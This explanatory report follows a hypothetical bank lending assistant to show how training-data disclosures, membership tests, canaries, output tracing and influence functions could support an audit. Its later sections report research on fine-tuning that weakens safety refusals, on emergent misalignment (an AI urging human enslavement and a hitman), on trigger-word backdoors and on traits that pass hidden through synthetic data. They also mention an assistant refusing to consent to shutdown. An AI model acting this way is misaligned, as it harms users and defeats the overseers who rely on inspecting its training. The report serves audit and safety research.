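OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a recent example, published the day before the model entered the EU market:

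| Field in the template | OpenAI's answer, condensed |
|---|---|
| Model dependencies | Not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model |
| Size | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Latest date of collection | "Some data collected no later than 6 August 2026" |
| Languages | Many, with strong English coverage |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl; others by general type only |
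| Licensed data | Neither yes nor no; "broad partnerships" that may include access to content |
| Other private data | Yes, with no dataset named |
| Crawling | By GPTBot; data from about March 2013 to May 2026; kinds of website but no domain names |
| User data | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs |
| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models |
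| Other sources | Data created by OpenAI and its vendors, including with experienced professionals |
| Copyright opt-outs | The crawler respects instructions that websites post for it |
| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" automated filters and classifiers |

This is much more than OpenAI disclosed in California. The names of the models that wrote synthetic data are particularly useful to an auditor, but the sizes are much less useful because the template's ranges are so broad. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, and the top range has no upper limit. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the AI Office for accepting broad ranges when Open Future had proposed precise figures for size and composition.

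OpenAI's summary comes fairly close to being useful on the question about the bakery's district, but OpenAI doesn't give the dated versions it used of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If the regulator knew the versions, it could search them for pages about the district, although it still wouldn't know which of those pages had passed OpenAI's filters. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports the same omission by most developers. The Lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, also found in August that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template calls for the most relevant domain names. OpenAI's answer a month later mentions only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*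 reports that the rule about listing a "top 10 percent" had caused confusion from the start.

The collection date could help a bank that tests a model on finished loans, because the training text may already include the outcomes of those loans. With GPT-6 Astra, the bank would know to be wary of any outcome reported before August 2026. The words "some data" leave it unclear whether OpenAI collected anything later, and the Lab criticises similar wording in Anthropic's summaries.

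OpenAI also states that its disclosures apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If the developer of the assistant's model had published a summary on these terms, the same document could have covered both the March and June versions, so the regulator could not have used it to find out what the update changed.

The field for model dependencies can show an auditor which other models' data to ask about. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 8B, for example, lists an earlier model, Mistral Small 3.1. The same document gives 31 July 2025 as its last update but 2 December 2025 as the model's release date, which suggests that nobody checked it very carefully.

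Compliance has improved from almost nothing. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Blankvoort and colleagues found five summaries across all developers by mid-January 2026. By early December, the count had reached 80.

The figure comes from AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one. The AI Office is investigating compliance.

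The Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, which is typical of the largest developers. The summary for Microsoft's Phi-4 got an F for usefulness. The highest grades went to smaller developers such as Pleias, which got an A+ on both, and the Swiss AI Initiative. The researchers designed the grading scheme themselves, so the exact grades matter less than their range, which shows that a developer can fill in the same template far more usefully than OpenAI did.

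### Whether more disclosure would be enough

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that laws like these rest on three fallacies. Lawmakers ask for information that doesn't serve their stated goals (a "specification gap"), fail to ensure that it is accurate (an "enforcement gap"), and assume that publishing it will change what developers do and what the public understands (an "impact gap").

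To show the specification gap, they match each goal to the least disclosure that would achieve it. Their levels of disclosure can be applied to the bakery's district:

| Level of disclosure | What the regulator gets | Would it answer the question about the district? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A description of the data and its origins | Only if it names sources that the regulator can search elsewhere |
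| Membership access | A yes or no on whether a given text is in the data, or a keyword search | Yes, with a keyword search |
| Subset access | Samples or parts of the data | Probably not |
| Full access | All the data | Yes |

Random samples are likely to miss the relevant text because it is rare. Ten trillion tokens make about 10 billion pages of 1,000 tokens each. If 5,000 of those pages discuss unpaid debts in the district, a random sample of a million pages will contain 0.5 of them on average, and about 61% of such samples will contain none. Large samples are better suited to broad questions, such as whether the data represents a bank's customers.

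AB 2013 and the EU template require only documentation, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that mandates membership access. The European Commission has separate powers to demand documents and evaluate models, but these don't let a bank's regulator search the data. Shen and colleagues also warn that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since a developer can correct for unrepresentative data during training, for example by giving some examples more weight.

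American food labels inspired many proposals for AI. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content, yet between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. California's AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. The state's attorney general would probably have to use its Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to do this. A private plaintiff would have to show a financial loss from the failure to disclose, which is harder than showing that a developer used their work.

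Training data is also harder to check than the vitamin content of food, because a laboratory can test the food but nobody can recover a complete list of sources from a finished model. Cryptographic proofs of what went into training may eventually help. For now, regulators may have to rely on complaints from people who happen to know a disclosure is wrong.

The bank's assistant is an example of the impact gap. An employee who reads that the developer crawled "region-specific portals" learns nothing that would change how the bank uses the assistant.

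Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even if lists of training data were more detailed, they might not produce accountability, because they would show what is in a dataset but not how or why developers chose it. Developers don't disclose how their crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that these decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Developers also improvise a great deal when they build a dataset, then document the process as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers can't see that there were choices they could contest.

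This criticism applies more strongly to the EU template than to AB 2013. California asks how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why the developer cleaned them, while the template covers the purpose of the crawlers but not why the developer kept or rejected a source. Public disclosures currently provide neither the contents of the training data nor the developer's reasons for its choices. In the bakery's case, the regulator would first need the contents, to find out whether the model learned from text about debts in the district, and then the reasons, to help decide whether the developer should have foreseen the problem.

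### Trade secrets and copyright claims

Developers have commercial reasons for disclosing so little. Goodwin compares the selection, mix and cleaning of data to a "secret recipe" that competitors could copy if it were disclosed in detail. In its appeal, xAI argues that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. These arguments are plausible for filters and proportions, which developers may have found through long and expensive experiments, but much less convincing for the version number of a public archive.

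Fear of copyright liability may be the stronger motive for withholding information about training data. Wan and colleagues think that continuing lawsuits discourage developers from disclosing their data, and note that Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. At $2,500 per violation, a developer would have to violate AB 2013 600,000 times to owe as much. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer might rationally break a disclosure law to avoid more serious liability under copyright or privacy law. Goodwin points out that the licences of third-party and open-source data are difficult to verify, so some developers may also be unsure which terms apply to their data.

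These pressures don't affect every company equally. IBM earned full marks on data acquisition and data properties. Wan and colleagues take the wide spread in companies' scores as a sign that transparency is largely a company's own choice. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value such information more than consumers do. A developer that has already trained on material of doubtful legality can't disclose as much as IBM does without risking a lawsuit.

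Developers can reasonably cite trade secrets for not publishing a full record of their training data, but that reason is weak when a regulator would keep the record confidential. Confidentiality is less reassuring to a developer worried about copyright claims, who may have to hand over the same records if someone sues.

Even in court, a disclosure may be incomplete. In a copyright case, Meta had by September 2026 identified only nine magazine issues, from a period of 17 years, as training material. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Nine was a suspiciously small number, but if a developer gave the bank's regulator a list of thousands of sources that left out one archive of regional newspapers, the regulator would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

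## Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data

If a developer's list of sources leaves out an archive of regional newspapers, the regulator could try to detect the archive by testing the model. People call this tracing, but they use the word for three different questions: whether a particular article was in the training data, whether the model's output resembles the article, and whether the model would behave differently if the developer had trained it without the article. Only the last question is about causes.

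An article on unpaid debts in the bakery's district could be in the training data without noticeably affecting the model. The assistant's reasons could repeat a phrase from the article that also appears in thousands of other documents. The texts that led the model to link the district with bad debts might share no wording with anything the assistant wrote.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

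Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced the basic version, in which the tester has one data record and black-box access to the model. They trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions differ between its training records and new ones. Classifiers from commercial services were vulnerable. One of the datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's inclusion is itself sensitive.

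With a language model, the usual test relies on likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to a text. Training makes the training text more probable, which lowers the model's loss on it:

Loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens. If a model gives the four tokens of a headline probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is 1.15. If training on the headline raises all four to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. The tester chooses a threshold and counts any text with a loss below it as part of the training data.

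According to the survey *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), some researchers attribute the success of membership tests to overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. Large language models overfit less, because developers train them on trillions of tokens and repeat most texts only a few times, if at all. Suppose that training on an article lowers its loss by 0.1, while the losses of unseen articles are spread evenly from 2 to 4 because some are more formulaic than others. Given one seen and one unseen article, a tester who picked the one with the lower loss would be right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because a low loss would mostly reflect how formulaic the article was. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that existing tests for whole documents failed on a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion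 tokens.

Some earlier results looked much better than this, partly because of how researchers built their benchmarks. To score a membership test, they need texts they know the model trained on and texts they know it didn't. They can easily find unseen texts by taking ones published after the developer stopped collecting data. But these texts are also newer, so a test can score well by picking up on recent names and events. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) cites an argument that such differences could explain much of the reported success.

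The same difficulty undermines membership tests as evidence in court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that the owner of a text has to show that the test would rarely flag the text if the model had not been trained on it. The owner can't measure this false-positive rate, because that would require copies of the model trained without the text. A newspaper might find that the test flags only 1% of the articles it published after the developer stopped collecting data. It still couldn't tell whether the rate for 2015 articles that the developer hadn't used was 1% or 30%.

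Membership tests also flag texts that merely resemble the training data. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine an auditor who uses such a test to convince a judge that a company trained on sensitive data. The company can discredit the auditor by showing how often the test flags similar records that the company never used. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar records that a model has memorised, but not which of them it trained on. This matters more to a newspaper suing over its own articles than to the bakery's regulator, who doesn't need to know which paper reported the debts. The regulator would still need to know the test's false-positive rate, though.

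### Planting a marker in advance

The owner of a text can test whether a model was trained on it, with a valid false-positive rate, by planting something random in the text before anyone collects it. Suppose a newspaper writes 100 random sentences, picks one at random, publishes it in its articles and keeps the other 99 secret. When a new model comes out, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 100. If the developer never trained on those articles, the published sentence has a 1 in 100 chance of having the lowest loss. The newspaper can therefore report a false-positive rate of 1% without knowing what else is in the training data. With 1,000 sentences, the rate would be 0.1%.

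Zhang and colleagues accept tests on such random markers, often called canaries, and on watermarked data as sound proof, along with data extraction, in which the model reproduces training text. If the model continues a court report word for word for several paragraphs, chance is not a plausible explanation, but the developer may have copied the report from another site.

A valid false-positive rate doesn't guarantee that the test will detect anything. In the copyright-trap experiment, researchers planted sequences in the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training text. Sequences of fewer than 50 tokens made documents no easier to detect, even when repeated 100 times. Longer sequences repeated up to 1,000 times did make documents easier to detect, but that much repetition could spoil the articles for readers, and a developer that removes duplicates might remove the traps too.

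*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) found that watermarks become harder to detect as the training data grows, but stay detectable if the model grows with it. It also confirmed that the approach was feasible on a 176-billion-parameter model. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries that readers can't notice, some of which steer the model's answers towards a topic. It reports a detection score above 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), even after full paraphrasing.

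A publisher can also hold back some articles at random and compare the model's losses on those with its losses on the published ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that this works only while the held-back texts stay private. Their own test uses training order to detect whether one model was derived from another.

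Markers can't help with articles that a newspaper published years ago without them. But the lending assistant's vendor, which uploads loan files to the developer's servers for fine-tuning, could add long random reference codes to the files and later test whether the developer had used them to train its next general-purpose model.

### Matching an output to training text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can search it for the words a model produces. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this within seconds. For one of the models, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

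The tool is fast because its builders sorted the data beforehand. They treated every position in the text as the start of a passage and put these passages in dictionary order. To find a phrase, the software looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase and repeats. A list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps.

The software finds the longest stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the data. It keeps the rarest ones, judged by how common their individual tokens are. For an average answer of 458 tokens, it keeps up to 23 stretches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the user's prompt and the answer. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds on average. In an early version, a human expert gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.90 out of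 3.

In one example, the model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found training documents containing the same words. A reader could open one and check the claim. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. If the developer had left that document out of the training data, the model would probably have learned the same fact from the others.

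The search can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers, such as variable names. Each new name breaks an exact match, so the tool was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first on passages longer than 15 tokens.

The most important output in the bakery's case is the single word "refuse", which is too short for the software to match usefully. The assistant's written reasons are longer, but they cited cash reserves when the postcode had a much larger effect. Searching for those words would lead the regulator to documents about cash reserves.

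The regulator could still use the same kind of index to search for the district's name. Liu and colleagues say that OLMoTrace can work for any model whose provider has the full training data. A developer that keeps its data secret could therefore run the search itself and show the regulator the results.

### Estimating what would change without a text

The direct way to find out whether a text affected a model is to retrain the model without that text. Doing this for every document would take too much computation, so researchers use influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, to estimate the result from the trained model.

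Let θ stand for all the model's weights, J for the total loss on the training data and L(z) for the loss on one training example, z. If training has found the weights where J is lowest, the gradient of J is zero there. Now give z a little extra weight, ε. At the new lowest point:

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how fast the weights move:

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

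H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. The auditor wants to know about a query, q, such as the bakery's application followed by the answer "refuse". By the chain rule, the effect on its loss is:

dL(q)/dε = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A negative result means that giving the example more weight makes the refusal more likely. Removing the example is the same as setting ε to −1, which reverses the sign of the estimated effect.

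This can go wrong even in a model with one weight. We can fit the line y = wx to the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4), with a loss of ½(wx − y)² for each. The best w is the sum of the xy values divided by the sum of the x² values, which is 10/6, or 1.667. Without (2, 4), the best w is 1, so removing that point changes w by −0.667.

In the estimate, H is the sum of the x² values, which is 6. The gradient for (2, 4) is (wx − y)x = (3.333 − 4) × 2 = −1.333. The estimated effect of removal is −1.333/6 = −0.222, which is a third of the true change.

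The estimate is too small because it divides by the full curvature of 6, although the point being removed supplies 4 of that. Dividing by the remaining 2 gives −0.667, the correct answer. The more a point determines the fit, the more curvature is lost when it is removed, so the method underestimates the influence of the most influential points by the largest factor. Such a point also pulls the line towards itself. The fitted line misses (2, 4) by only 0.667, but would miss it by 2 if that point were left out of the fit.

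Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for the lost curvature. In simple models like this one, they multiply the estimate by 1/(1 − h), where h is the point's leverage, which here is its share of the curvature. For (2, 4), h is 4/6, so the multiplier is 3.

| Points removed | Actual change in w | Influence estimate | Rescaled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | −0.667 | −0.222 | −0.667 |
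| One of the (1, 1) points | +0.133 | +0.111 | +0.133 |
| Both (1, 1) points | +0.333 | +0.222 | +0.267 |

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, using images, text and sound. The standard estimates were usually too small, while the rescaled ones were close to the results of retraining. But even with rescaling, removing both (1, 1) points has more effect than their separate estimates suggest, as the last row of the table shows, because each point partly stands in for the other. Similarly, if thousands of pages discuss debts in the bakery's district, removing any one page might change almost nothing, even if together they caused the refusals.

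### Influence functions on language models

The exact formula is unusable on a large language model because a Hessian for 52 billion weights would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and many different sets of weights may do equally well.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) handles the Hessian's size with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the model's layers as independent and replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with a combination of two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. The two smaller tables have a million entries each. EK-FAC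 then adjusts the approximation's curvature in each direction, which takes another million numbers.

The researchers also needed a gradient for every training text they considered. Computing these for the whole corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining the model, so they either used a keyword search to select 10,000 candidate texts for each query or computed each text's gradient once and reused it for many queries.

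They applied this to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential texts included a science-fiction scene about a computer named Hal and a story about a man close to death in a desert. A search for matching words would probably have missed both.

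Influence was generally spread over many texts instead of a handful. It fell almost to zero when phrases related to the answer came before phrases related to the prompt. By this measure, an article that mentioned the bakery's district before its debts could have much more influence than one that mentioned the debts first.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge serious limits. They searched only part of the pretraining data, left out some of the models' weights and did not study fine-tuning. They acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks poorly match the results of actual retraining. The functions come closer to estimating the effect of nudging the finished model towards one text while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to what they were.

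### How well the estimates agree with retraining

A newer method, MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), follows the effect of each example through the whole training run instead of estimating it from the final weights. It works backwards from the answer through each training step and calculates how counting an example slightly more or less would have altered every later update. To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random portions of the data, retrained the model and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. When they removed 1% of the data used to fine-tune a model with 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more.

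MAGIC also concerns one particular model, which is what an auditor of the March version needs. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models because of random choices, such as the order of the examples. Most methods predict the average over such runs, but MAGIC holds these choices fixed, so the auditor would need a record of them.

Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That is practical for a small fine-tuning job, but hardly for pretraining a leading model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the computation needed for many queries by measuring combinations of them. They fine-tuned a language model with 92 million parameters and checked their predictions against 300 retrained copies. Running MAGIC separately for each of 500 queries gave a correlation of 0.995. With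 100 backward passes through training instead of 500, the best method reached 0.55, and with 50 it reached 0.39.

A high correlation for random removals doesn't show whether a method finds the texts that an auditor would recognise as the source. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this with small models. They trained one on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as sentences naming both Warsaw and Poland. The full model correctly recalled roughly 660 of the facts that Wikipedia covered well enough. The filtered model failed to recall only 261 of these, so it had learned many facts without their most obvious sources.

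The researchers also checked whether influence functions would identify the missing sentences for the facts that the filtered model did lose. At best, 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names. With one common method, 66% mentioned only one of them. Such sentences may have helped the model learn the fact, since names that appear often become likely answers. But the researchers warn that errors in attribution could lead to unwarranted blame.

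The training documents behind a fact are harder to find when many of them repeat it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model with 4 billion parameters invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When each fact had one document, a method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK recovered less than 10%, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. A plain keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented names were distinctive.

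Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the usual loss function. Its gradient for each token includes the factor (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token. If p is 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so the tokens the model has learned best contribute very little. In tests on invented facts, removing this factor and scoring each document by its few strongest tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, but nobody has shown that this method would find the source of a lending model's prejudice about a district.

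Researchers have rarely retrained the largest models to check influence estimates. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) limited its main retraining checks to models with 160 million parameters because of the cost. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes recent findings that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the training data.

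### What a regulator could conclude

These methods need very different access, and the ones that need least access support the weakest conclusions about causes.

| Method | Access needed | What a positive result would support |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood test | The text and the model's token probabilities | A hint that the developer trained on this text or a similar one |
| Random marker | Token probabilities, and a marker planted before collection | The developer trained on the marked text, with a known chance of error |
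| Word-for-word matching | The output and the full training data, or a developer willing to search it | The same words are in the training data |
| Influence functions | Weights and training data | These texts are worth testing as possible causes |
| MAGIC | Training data, code, settings and the original random choices | Removing these texts would probably change this model's output by about this much |
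| Retraining | Training data, code, settings and any parent model | Removing these texts does change the output |

A negative result from most of these methods is weak evidence. A developer could have trained a model on a marker that it did not memorise. An article could also have influenced the assistant indirectly, if an earlier model was trained on it and generated synthetic training data for the assistant.

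In the bakery's case, the regulator should probably start with the vendor's loan files. There are only several thousand of them, and repeating the fine-tuning would take very little compute compared with pretraining. If the developer still has the March parent model, the vendor can fine-tune it again without some of the files and measure how its behaviour changes, an effect that influence functions only approximate.

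The vendor fine-tunes the parent model five times on all the files and five times without the files from the bakery's district. It also does five runs without the same number of randomly chosen files, in case having less data changes the results. The auditor then puts the bakery's application through each model 200 times, using the bank's March configuration. These results are invented:

| Files used for fine-tuning | Refusals, average of five models | Range |
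|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 75–84% |
| Without the district's files | 40% | 33–46% |
| Without the same number of random files | 79% | 73–84% |

The regulator could conclude that the district's loan files caused a large part of the problem. Removing the files cuts refusals by 40 percentage points, compared with 60 for changing the postcode, so the files seem to account for about two thirds of the postcode's effect. The vendor could then check those files for the fault, such as a shortage of approved loans.

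The remaining 20 points could come from the bank's lending policy or from the developer's training. If rerunning the application without the policy makes no difference, the regulator could ask the developer to search its training data for mentions of the district and rank the results with influence functions. That might produce a plausible list of newspaper articles, but confirming that they caused the refusals would require pretraining the model again without them.

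## How adaptation changes a model, and how to test which model it came from

In the retraining experiment, the vendor's loan files accounted for about two thirds of the postcode's effect on the bakery's application. An audit of the developer's model could not have found that part of the effect, because the vendor's fine-tuning introduced it. The rest may have come from the developer's model, and an auditor who knows which model the assistant was built on can look up that model's known faults. The auditor therefore needs to know how much of what others have found about the parent model still holds after fine-tuning, and whether the vendor has named the right parent.

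Adapted models far outnumber originals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 labelled derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, a website where people share model weights, and no one will audit each of those derivatives from scratch.

### Harmless data can weaken safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse requests such as writing malware. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was an early demonstration that ordinary fine-tuning can undo some of this training. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers, going through the data once. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share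 of answers that got a 5.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Each dataset came with its own system prompt, so the "before" figures differ for the same model. The researchers used the same prompt before and after fine-tuning, so it can't explain the increases. Fraud and economic harm, which both matter to a bank, were among the categories that weakened most consistently.

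Newer models behave similarly. *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned several models on harmless data from different fields, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused less often than the models they came from, and the largest drop was 64.5 percentage points. If fine-tuning were as likely to raise the refusal rate as to lower it, at least 15 of 16 would refuse less often in only about one in 3,900 experiments. That calculation assumes the results are independent, but models with the same parent aren't fully independent.

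The closest case to the lending assistant is probably in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, which tested models fine-tuned on 5,000 real customer-support messages about bookings. Fine-tuning cut their average rate of strong refusals from 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages contained personal data, and the vendor's loan files presumably contain a lot of it. Models trained on messages with personal data also leaked such data in some of their harmful answers.

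Fine-tuning can also improve safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning consistently improved safety in one model, UltraMedical, but reduced it in three others. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that models often improved on one safety test and got worse on another.

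Some of this disagreement comes from how safety is measured. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges can't score reliably. Its conclusions about fine-tuning also changed with the choice of benchmark and judge.

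For the lending assistant, a refusal rate the developer measured before release therefore applies only to the developer's weights. *SafeTune* recommends measuring every deployed version instead of guessing from the kind of data its maker used. The vendor fine-tuned the assistant once before June and once after, so an auditor would need to test both versions with the same questions and the same judge.

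### Narrow training can change unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned, and refusal tests can miss this. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 invented coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

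But its answers to questions unrelated to code changed too. When asked for its thoughts about AI, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. When a user complained about a husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

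In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns the intent implied by the answers, and that giving someone flawed code without telling them implies malice. Many details of the mechanism remain unclear.

The insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests, so they could do fairly well on a test like the one with 330 harmful instructions. A vendor that only tested its model's coding would also miss the problem. The questions have to be broad, and their format matters because misaligned answers became more common when the researchers asked the models to answer in Python code, even in some models that had seemed unaffected. An auditor of the lending assistant should therefore ask some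 questions unrelated to lending in the format of a loan application.

Even then, the auditor could miss a model that misbehaves only when the user's message contains a particular trigger word. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can produce such a model.

The vendor has no reason to train on deliberately bad advice, and the secure-code control suggests that ordinary loan files would not cause misalignment. The risk is higher if the files record advice that worked against customers. Betley and colleagues review work by other researchers in which narrow datasets, including one of risky financial advice, produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. An audit of the developer's model before the fine-tuning could not have detected any misalignment that the fine-tuning introduced.

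### Traits can pass through data that looks harmless

Reading the vendor's training examples would let an auditor avoid these problems when the examples contain insecure code, at least if the auditor knows about security. This works less well when another model wrote the examples, as happens in distillation.

Betley and colleagues told a language model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences alone. The resulting models gave misaligned answers, mostly to questions phrased like the number-continuation tasks. Numbers from a model without the evil instruction had almost no effect. However, the evil model's sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911, which could have made an attentive reader suspicious.

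*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported a subtler version. According to the summary in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a teacher model can pass behavioural traits to a student model through seemingly unrelated training data. This happens mainly when the two models share a base model, and a simplified calculation suggests why.

Suppose both models start with the same weights, θ, and further training changes the teacher's weights to θ + δ. The change δ contains the trait. Both models then process the same input, such as a sequence of numbers, and each produces one number as output. Let g be the gradient of the student's output, which measures how much that output would shift if each weight changed slightly. If δ is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g·δ. A training step that makes the student imitate the teacher changes the student's weights by

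η (g·δ) g

where η is the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply it by δ:

η (g·δ) g·δ = η (g·δ)²

A square is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input moves the student in the teacher's direction or not at all.

Suppose a model has two weights, δ is (1, 2), and the trait depends on the second weight. If g is (3, 1) for some sequence of numbers, then g·δ is 5. With η at 0.02, the student's weights change by (0.3, 0.1). The second weight has moved towards the teacher's, although the student was trained only on numbers. If the student starts from a different base model, its gradients differ and the product can be positive or negative, so nothing pushes it consistently towards the trait. Real training takes many larger steps, so this explains the tendency but doesn't predict its strength.

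Reading or filtering the examples therefore can't rule out such a transfer. An auditor should also ask which model wrote them and whether it shares a base with the model trained on them. Some developers now name the models that wrote their synthetic data, as OpenAI did in its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether understanding the parent helps with its descendants

In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues asked how much a base model and the many models adapted from it share internal mechanisms, which is sometimes called the one-model-many-models question. If they share most of them, researchers could study a popular base model once, at great expense, and auditors could reuse the results thousands of times.

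Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, found something in between when they used sparse autoencoders to follow features from a base model into the chat model made from it. During fine-tuning, some existing features had drifted and begun to respond to harmful instructions. The researchers intervened on these features and confirmed that they help produce the chat model's refusals.

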